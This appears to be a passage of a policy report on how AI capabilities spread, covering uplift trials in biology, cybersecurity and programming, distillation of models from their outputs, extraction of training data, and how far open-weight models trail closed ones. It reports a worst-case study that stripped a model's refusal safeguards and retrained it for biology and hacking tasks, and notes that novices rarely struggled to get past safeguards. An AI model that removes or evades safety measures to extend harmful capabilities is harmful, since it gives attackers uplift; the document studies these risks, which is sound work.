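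The largest difference is that model weights are much easier to copy than nuclear plants. Helping another state build a plant takes engineers, equipment and years of work, and the supplier has to repeat most of that work for the next customer. Kroenig's 12 recipients span four decades. Thousands of people can download the same weights in a day, and any of them can pass the file on. A weapon design can spread in the same way, but it is of little use without fissile material, whereas a model can run on chips that anyone can rent. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to the spread of chips and data centres than to the spread of weights.

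The need for practical skill slows the spread of both technologies, though in AI it slows builders much more than users. Training a frontier model takes experience that few people have, and hired engineers can supply it, much as visiting technicians did in Pakistan. Running a downloaded model such as BLOOM takes far less experience, and most users don't need even that because hosting services can run the model for them.

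Civil nuclear aid also comes with controls that AI developers and donors mostly lack. Miller attributes the weak link between power reactors and weapons largely to decades of effort to weaken it. Inspectors visit the reactors, and suppliers can threaten to withhold fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A developer that provides its model through an API has similar leverage, because it can cut a customer off. A donor has no such leverage over a laboratory once the money is spent, and neither does a researcher over the readers of a published method. The apparent safety of civil reactors is therefore a poor reason to assume that early help to AI developers is safe.

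## Experiments on what people can do with a finished model

Researchers can test directly what a finished AI model adds, which the nuclear record can't show for a finished product. They give people a model and a task, then compare the results with those of similar people without the model, or with what other models can do. The most informative experiments cover skilled users who retrain a model, novices in biology, and experienced programmers.

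### Skilled users who have the weights

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, a team at the company tried to find out how dangerous a skilled user could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute, who could do a lot of further training but couldn't build such a model from scratch. In the terms used earlier, this attacker falls between a skilled user and a small developer.

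The team first removed the model's trained-in safeguards, as anyone with the weights could, so that it no longer refused harmful requests. They then trained it further on biology questions, which it answered using a web browser, and on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, cybersecurity exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

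The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It scored higher than experts on written questions about biological threats, but experts were still better at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than R1 with a browser.

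Those few points approximate the marginal risk of the release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained version did not reach "High" capability, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

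OpenAI was judging its own product and had an interest in releasing it. But Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss. The other open models could probably have scored higher with the same retraining, so the release may have added even less than the scores suggest. However, the team used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

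In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes several linked steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most of the failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too early on approaches that were working, and had little to do with security knowledge. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but needing so many would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

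Most of this attacker's capability therefore came from the downloaded model. A seven-figure budget and OpenAI's own training software added some capability in biology and almost none in cybersecurity.

### What cheap work after training adds

An earlier review, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), put the value of such work much higher. It looked at ways of improving a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use tools, writing better prompts, or generating several answers and picking the best. It expressed each improvement as the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. At the growth rate in the worked example, a fivefold increase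 is about seven months of progress at the frontier, and a twentyfold increase about 13 months.

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Raising training compute fivefold means buying an additional four times the original amount, so a technique that had the same effect for 1% of the original training cost was about 400 times cheaper. On these figures, a dollar spent improving a finished model did far more than a dollar spent on more training compute, as attenuation would predict.

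However, these figures describe the models of 2023, and different techniques improved different tasks. Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results rather than running their own experiments. Since then, developers have done much of this work before release. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to browse the web and use tools, which may explain why the 2025 team found so little left to gain. Having the model answer a biology question several times and taking the most common answer didn't help. No additional method the team tried in cybersecurity raised scores by more than four percentage points.

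If that is typical, users who download a recent model already get many of the improvements that users in 2023 had to add themselves. But one study of one model is weak evidence, and its team tested only fairly simple scaffolding.

### Novices in a laboratory

Most users can't retrain a model and can only ask it for help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on how much this helps them in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

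The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to use the internet alone. The rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which of the laboratory's materials they needed.

The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

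A difference this small could easily be due to chance, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

More sensitive measures slightly favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and some harm, but it makes a very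 large benefit unlikely. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The chat logs suggest some reasons for the small effect. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Novices may not have known enough to notice these errors. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

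All the participants also had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, which most novices lack. They didn't have to acquire anything or combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial therefore can't show how far someone would get with a model and no laboratory.

Other laboratory evidence is sparse. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of whether models help people create chemical, biological and similar threats, lists two earlier laboratory experiments. They had eight and ten participants, too few for a firm conclusion.

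### Novices at a screen

Models help novices much more when the whole task takes place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had studied subjects such as English or philosophy. Accuracy rose a little more than threefold, from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with models. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds.

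Experts had taken four of these tests without AI, and novices with models beat them on three. The models often did better still when they answered alone. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices averaged 5.1% unaided and 27.7% with models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on this test and that virologists scored 22.1% in their own areas of expertise. The novices thus gained a little under 60% of what they would have gained by submitting the leading model's answers. This estimate is rough because they had a choice of several models.

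Participants with models may have trusted them too little. Of these participants, 83% tried to check the models' answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. But following a model's advice without checking it is a poor strategy for novices when the model is wrong, as it often was about DNA assembly in the laboratory.

The models gave participants no advantage on one set of problems, in virus design. All participants had received a published paper that described the method they needed. The average score was 0.58 out of 1 without models and 0.53 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper had already given participants the help a model would have provided. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable, but it fits Shevlane and Dafoe's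 point that information adds little for people who would have had it anyway.

Developers can filter requests made through an API, but not requests to a copy of the model that someone runs from released weights. In the study, this ability seems to have made little practical difference to novices. Nearly 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, although many of the models were closed.

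### Experienced programmers

Programmers have the computers and training to use a model's output and can check whether the code works, so they might gain more than novices in a laboratory. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, calls it the first independent randomised trial among the studies it covers.

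The 16 programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI tools were allowed, most programmers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI features.

Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

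These programmers knew their code very well, and their large projects had strict quality standards, so the tools may have had little to add. Earlier experiments with simpler, artificial tasks found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, and studies of several kinds of work tend to find larger benefits for less experienced people. Becker and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show that AI tools are useless elsewhere, or that later models wouldn't help in the same setting.

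METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. Ten of the original programmers took part again.

| Programmers | Tools from | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

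The results for the original programmers suggest a large improvement in less than a year. But both of the later intervals include zero effect, and the second experiment probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some programmers would not take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, though METR had also cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others found it hard to record their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

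METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It still thinks that programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the true benefit is probably larger than its estimates.

Surveys avoid some of these problems. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating with AI, rather than how much time they saved, because people with AI tools may take on different tasks. But their answers are self-reports, and the programmers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower.

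### What the user still has to supply

The earlier formula for the gain to third parties ended at the point where a model gets out. These experiments suggest that it needs another factor:

(gain that gets out) × (share that the user can put to use)

This share was a little under 60% for novices answering the virology questions. In the laboratory trial, the benefit in the core sequence was too small to detect. A capable model slowed the programmers in early 2025. A share between zero and one can't represent a slowdown, so the formula is at best a rough guide.

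The benefit of helping a developer therefore keeps shrinking after the model is finished. Users avoid the cost of developing the model, but they still need practical skill, time, and whatever equipment the task requires. The loss at this stage depends on the task and the user, and it can be larger than the losses at earlier steps.

A novice with a good open-weight model might gain more from a laboratory or a patient teacher than from a slightly better model, which complicates the ranking of different kinds of help. Easy-to-use software can also help people use more of a model's capability without any improvement to the weights, as WormGPT did for petty fraudsters.

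However, all these trials used models that are now out of date. At the growth rate in the worked example, effective compute at the frontier grew 15-fold in the year after the laboratory trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

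There is some evidence that stronger models help people more. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a controlled trial in which help from Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold, compared with 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. A novice could still fail even with accurate guidance.

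A better model should help with some of the obstacles in the laboratory trial more than others. It would make fewer of the mistakes about DNA sequences and materials that held participants back in assembling DNA. It could also prompt a novice to upload a photograph when they don't think to. It would help less with unsteady hands or contaminated cells, and not at all with the lack of a laboratory. For work on a screen, a better model may make the user's skill much less important, because it can do more of the task alone. The models that answered the biology questions alone already did better than most of the novices they were supposed to assist.

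No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, so these expectations about laboratory work remain untested.

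## Experiments on copying a model from its outputs

The people in those trials used a model's output as advice. A developer can instead distill the model by training another one on its output, as several groups did with R1's output.

### From a prompt to a trained student

The developer first chooses its prompts. It can target specific skills by deciding what to ask and how often, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out. The developer then collects the teacher's outputs, which may be bare answers, worked solutions, reasoning traces or records of the teacher using software tools. In maths and programming, it can check the results and discard the wrong ones.

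Next, it fine-tunes the student. The training code shows the student a prompt x and the beginning of the teacher's response, then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more probable. For a response made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the code minimises

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to each token the teacher actually wrote. This is the same calculation that developers use for text written by people, and it doesn't require the teacher's weights.

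Many developers follow distillation with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on the same maths questions. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both, though limited resources meant this combination was tested only on models with up to 3 billion weights.

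They also measured how often a model solved a problem at least once in many attempts. Distillation raised this figure more than reinforcement learning did, but reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy more. This is probably because imitating a teacher gives the student new approaches, some of which it uses badly, and reinforcement learning then makes it use the ones that work more often. DeepSeek trained R1 in three such cycles, using output from each improved version to start the next. Javaheri and colleagues expect a company copying a closed model to add that model's outputs to those of its own improved versions, or to use them instead.

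### How a product becomes an input

Infobae's *China usa modelos de IA de Estados Unidos para entrenar sistemas propios* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. It quotes a former Alibaba engineer, who says distillation is appealing because a Chinese team can keep and reuse the answer from one expensive query to an American model.

The answers used to copy a model can be very cheap. DeepSeek trained its smaller reasoning models on 800,000 examples. If each were 5,000 tokens long, generating them all at the API price quoted earlier for DeepSeek v3 would cost about $4,400. Even at 20 times that price, they would cost under $100,000, a tiny fraction of what the leading developers spend on expert-written data.

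These answers also carry know-how, because a worked solution shows how to break a problem down. Without them, the student's developer would have to pay people to write such solutions or wait for its own model to find them by trial and error. The developer can reuse the collection for later students until its own models start producing better answers, which makes the collection more like a training method than a set of weights.

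Well-funded developers also use finished models this way. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written by a researcher at the non-profit institute Ai2, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Ai2's own Olmo models draw on a mix of open and closed models. The idea of attenuation does not obviously apply to a finished product that is also an input.

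### Early imitations copied style better than ability

Researchers at Stanford University showed how cheap the process could be with Alpaca, which they released in March 2023. They had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model expand 175 human-written tasks into 52,000 instructions with responses, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion weights, on the results. The OpenAI outputs cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a blind comparison, members of the team preferred Alpaca's responses 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

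In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) questioned what such comparisons measure. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' responses as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the starting models and ChatGPT. The exceptions were tasks that the training examples covered well.

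The students had learned to write in ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters often didn't notice factual errors. Adding imitation data made little difference to the test scores, while starting from a larger model improved them considerably. The paper concluded that open-source developers would gain more from building better base models (models that have had their main training but no fine-tuning) than from collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

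However, Gudibande and colleagues also found that training a student model on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of factual question clearly improved its answers to that kind of question. A company that needed one narrow skill could therefore get real help from another company's API, even in 2023.

### What reasoning traces changed

In 2023, ChatGPT's answers usually gave a result with a short explanation. A student model trained on reasoning traces can also imitate how the teacher model reached its answers.

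DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on examples that R1 generated, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same starting model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples.

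Differences between the experiments may explain why that result seems to contradict the finding that reinforcement learning usually beats distillation. R1 was vastly larger than its students and supplied 800,000 examples, whereas Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a teacher with 14 billion weights and gave both methods the same questions. Distillation probably works best when the teacher is much more capable than the student and the student's developer can collect many of the teacher's outputs.

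Three other projects soon got large gains from much smaller datasets. All three fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

| Student | Source of the reasoning | Examples | 2024 AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Alibaba's QwQ | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| s1 | Google's Gemini Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| LIMO | R1 and other models | 817 | 57.1% |
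| DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% |

Sky-T1, from the University of California, Berkeley, cost about $450 to train. Training s1, a Stanford-led project, took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost a few tens of dollars at rental prices. Making s1 continue reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped raised its score to 56.7%. The starting model scored between 16% and 27%, depending on who ran the test.

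The scores are imprecise because the competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points. The advertised costs leave out the teacher, the starting model and failed experiments. Still, a gain of seven or more problems for such small sums is far more than the 2023 imitators achieved.

The s1 team chose its 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000. Training on the whole pool took more than 50 times as much computing and produced a model that solved one more problem. A thousand solutions can't teach a model much mathematics, so the student model probably already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned to apply it in long, careful attempts.

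### Why traces helped on one maths test and barely on another

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested a student model with less of the relevant knowledge in *The Distillation Game*, and it gained much less from imitation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Meta's 3-billion-weight model, on about 5,000 problems for each of two tests, GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and MATH (harder problems from mathematics competitions).

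Some student models trained on only questions and final answers. Others also trained on reasoning from three commercial models. The developers of those commercial models hide the full reasoning traces, and Allouah and colleagues describe the reasoning used for training as summaries. Another student trained on the full traces of an open teacher model, a version of Qwen with 7 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

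| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Full traces from the open teacher | About 57% | 15.17% |

Training on reasoning as well as answers raised the GSM8K score by about 50 percentage points more than training on answers alone, and the MATH score by one to five points more. The scores before this training probably understate what the model knew, because a model that has only learned to continue text may not stop and give an answer in the form a test requires. Part of the gain on each test therefore probably came from learning how to respond.

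The gap between the two tests seems to come mainly from the student or how it learned, rather than from the teacher. The open teacher did make more mistakes on the harder problems, scoring 87% on GSM8K and 62% on MATH, but training on the commercial models' reasoning produced much the same results as training on the open teacher's traces.

Longer problems also give a student more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 85% of the time and any mistake spoils the answer, it will solve 52% of four-step problems (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52) but only 14% of 12-step problems (0.85¹² ≈ 0.14). These numbers are chosen to resemble the results, and real problems don't divide so neatly, but the example shows how a student could copy a method well enough for arithmetic and still fail most competition problems. Those problems also draw on algebra, geometry and number theory that the student may not have learned.

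The student's small size doesn't fully explain the low MATH scores either. DeepSeek's smallest R1 student, with half as many weights, scored 83.9% on a 500-problem selection from MATH. It started from a Qwen model that Alibaba had trained for mathematics, and it learned from 800,000 examples instead of 5,000. Its test also allowed very long answers, whereas Allouah and colleagues stopped their open teacher's reasoning after 1,024 tokens, which would cut off more solutions on MATH than on GSM8K. Their students received no reinforcement learning, so MATH scores of 12 to 16% are a poor estimate of what a determined developer could achieve.

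### What the hidden traces add

If traces are so useful, hiding them should make a closed model less valuable as a source of training data. OpenAI tested this for cybersecurity and described the study on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained two kinds of student from the same pretrained model. One learned from what users normally see, which is the final response, a summary of the reasoning and a record of the tools used. The other learned from the teacher's exact traces.

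The training tasks involved programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report. OpenAI worried that a student model could learn skills from such harmless work and later apply them to attacks. The teacher model's refusals would offer little protection, because nobody would have asked it for help with an attack.

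After fine-tuning, the students that had seen exact traces usually did better on the cybersecurity tests than those that had seen only summaries. After further training by reinforcement learning, they did better only at the largest inference budget tested (the amount of computing a model could use to work out its answers). At smaller budgets, the students that had seen only summaries did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the result more favourably for exact traces, reporting an advantage at "higher inference budgets".

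This may be because exact traces teach a student model to produce long chains of reasoning, which help only if it has enough computing power to finish them. If so, exact traces could help a state or a large company more than a small criminal group, because the larger organizations could more easily pay for long runs.

OpenAI takes the results as evidence that protecting traces can limit the spread of cyber capabilities, but it is reporting on its own models and has a commercial interest in keeping their traces private. The press reports give the direction of the differences but not their size. The comparison also can't show how much the students gained from distillation overall, because both learned from the same teacher.

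Javaheri and colleagues also found that, among small maths models, students trained on approximate versions of the teacher's reasoning improved about as much as students trained on the full traces, once reinforcement learning followed. Imperfect examples seem to be enough to get a student model started, and it can then learn from its own successes. Hiding traces may therefore hold back a developer with little computing power more than one with enough for extensive further training.

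### Whether a stronger teacher makes a better student

Most distillation through an API changes a model after its main training. Someone who has the teacher's weights can also distill during the main training, because they can compute the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Lu and Liu (2026) studied this in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* by pairing a 1.7-billion-parameter student, trained on 50 billion tokens, with 24 teachers of different sizes, each trained on 10 billion to 300 billion tokens.

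At every token, the student learned partly from the real text and partly from the teacher's probabilities. With the best mix of the two, even a teacher that was smaller than the student and trained on less text improved the student's average test accuracy by 1.3%. A teacher identical to the student except for the random choices made during training improved it by 1.5%.

Stronger teachers usually helped more, but only up to a point. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student raised the student's accuracy by 4.3%, while the largest, with 8 billion weights, raised it by 2.8%. Lu and Liu attribute such reversals to a poor match between teacher and student and to teachers trained for too long.

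These percentages are relative to a starting accuracy of 40.1%, so the largest gain is less than two percentage points. Training a model of the same size on six times as much text, without a teacher, gave 43.2%. Learning from the best same-sized teacher closed roughly half the accuracy gap between student and teacher, and learning from the largest teacher closed about a sixth of a wider gap.

The study suggests that a better teacher doesn't make the student proportionally better, so a rival with a somewhat weaker open model may already have a teacher that is nearly as useful for some training. It doesn't show that a company copying a frontier model through an API would do just as well copying a weak one, because API customers don't normally receive probabilities for every possible token and the models in the study were tiny by commercial standards.

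### Recovering some of the original training data

A model's outputs may also contain material its developer trained it on. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for examples from later training, when developers teach a model skills such as following instructions, reasoning and mathematics. Companies often keep these examples secret because they are expensive to make and give an advantage over competitors.

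Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2, an Ai2 model with 13 billion weights, only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. This marker first appears in later training, so models tend to follow it with text that resembles the examples from that stage. The team generated a million samples this way and compared them with the 939,000 examples that Ai2 had used in one stage of the model's later training. They could do this only because Ai2 publishes its training data.

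Few of the samples were exact copies. In one case, the model reproduced a maths question and its correct answer but changed some of the wrong options. This copy scored 0.70 for similarity of characters, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for counting a text as memorised, but 0.986 for similarity of meaning. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching characters undercounts the recoverable data at least tenfold. A base model they trained on generated examples recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

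Many maths exercises follow the same pattern, so a close match in meaning doesn't always prove that the model memorised a particular example. This hardly matters to a developer that wants training data, because an equivalent exercise is about as useful as the original.

Anyone who releases weights may therefore also release part of a dataset they meant to keep. Some of the recovered examples may have come from another developer, because Ai2's models partly learned from other companies' models. The technique doesn't directly work on closed models, because their users don't normally control the opening marker. But if closed models also repeat parts of their training data in ordinary answers, a company that distils them is partly training on that data too.

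### What the student has to bring

Training s1 took only a few dollars because Alibaba had already spent far more training the Qwen2.5 model it started from. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the earlier approximation of 6 × N × D, a model with 32 billion weights would need about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that much text. The seven H100-hours used to train s1 provide at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The main training stage therefore used at least 100,000 times as much computing as s1's reasoning training.

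To test how much that earlier training mattered, the LIMO team trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 examples. The newer model scored 57.1% on the AIME, and the older one about 10%. The two generations differed in more than one way, but Alibaba had trained the newer one on much more text, including more mathematics. The benefit of the same teacher's work therefore depended heavily on the starting model.

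One would expect this from the usual division of training into stages. Lu (2025) writes in *On-Policy Distillation* that the main stage teaches a model language, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world, while later training brings out particular behaviour, such as solving maths problems step by step. Distillation is a cheap way to do the later training. It can also add specific knowledge if the student sees enough examples, but a few thousand answers can't replace the trillions of words of text used in the main stage. Real campaigns can be much larger than these experiments. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cites Anthropic's count of more than 16 million interactions by MiniMax and two other Chinese companies.

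The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that a student model can acquire its teacher's core capabilities without the safety measures. The teacher's refusals enter the training data only if the student's developer chooses to include them.

Developers also can't learn how to make the next teacher model from a collection of answers. Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for later-stage training at the Chinese company ByteDance, gave this as a reason for avoiding distillation in a speech on 3 December 2026. Zhu said that adding several trillion tokens of good distilled data quickly makes a model much better, but its developers then can't tell whether their own pretraining work was any good. The speech, printed in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026), also explained why ByteDance was behind the leading American companies, so Zhu had a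 reason to present slower progress as a principled choice. But according to Infobae, the Chinese researchers who trained a Qwen model on o1's answers in 2024 similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on their suppliers' advances.

An open-weight release gives small developers a better starting model, which makes every available teacher model more useful to them, including closed ones. A donor who funds a better open base model could therefore increase what other developers learn from companies the donor never funded.

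## What happened when models and tools were made widely available

BLOOM was free to download from July 2022, but running it took eight high-end chips. Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in early 2023 while the company was still vetting applicants for access, came in smaller sizes. The smallest had 7 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 14 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming graphics card.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, the next generation, for commercial use. The leak therefore gave people Meta would have turned down access to such weights four or five months earlier, and did little for researchers it would have approved. Later releases, by Meta and then mostly by Chinese companies, are better evidence of how much published weights help outsiders, because several groups have measured how good those models were.

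### How far the best open models trail

Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the gap at three months and 7 points.

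*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score and the release of its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December Kimi was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

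A lag measured this way drops when someone releases a better open model and then grows by a day every day, so an average is more informative than a single measurement. It is also measured from public release, and closed developers may have had equally good models in private for some time before that.

The choice of test matters too. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open model at the time, and several groups tried to identify which closed models it matched. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both hacking and general ability in its *Assessment of Z.ai's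 GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI's short tasks each test a specific skill, while one of its longer simulated attacks takes 32 steps through a company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got no further. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan, and it gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks.

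AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking for open models released from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. It warned that this didn't show whether open models would soon repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported the lag of six to seven months mentioned earlier, which was for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. His tests differed from AISI's, so the two results don't establish a trend.

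Tests with public questions can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. On a public set of science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. On a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Both science scores are also close to the maximum, which would hide a real difference even if nobody had trained on the questions.

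Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October so that 60% of it depends on private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one widened from 3 points to 12. Harder questions may explain part of the increase, since they spread scores out. The open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best models that anyone could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and below one of Anthropic's smaller models.

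Moonshot's release of Kimi a week later therefore raised the top score among open models by 14 points in a day. Claude Fable 5.2 soon took the overall lead with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That put it 19 points ahead of Kimi.

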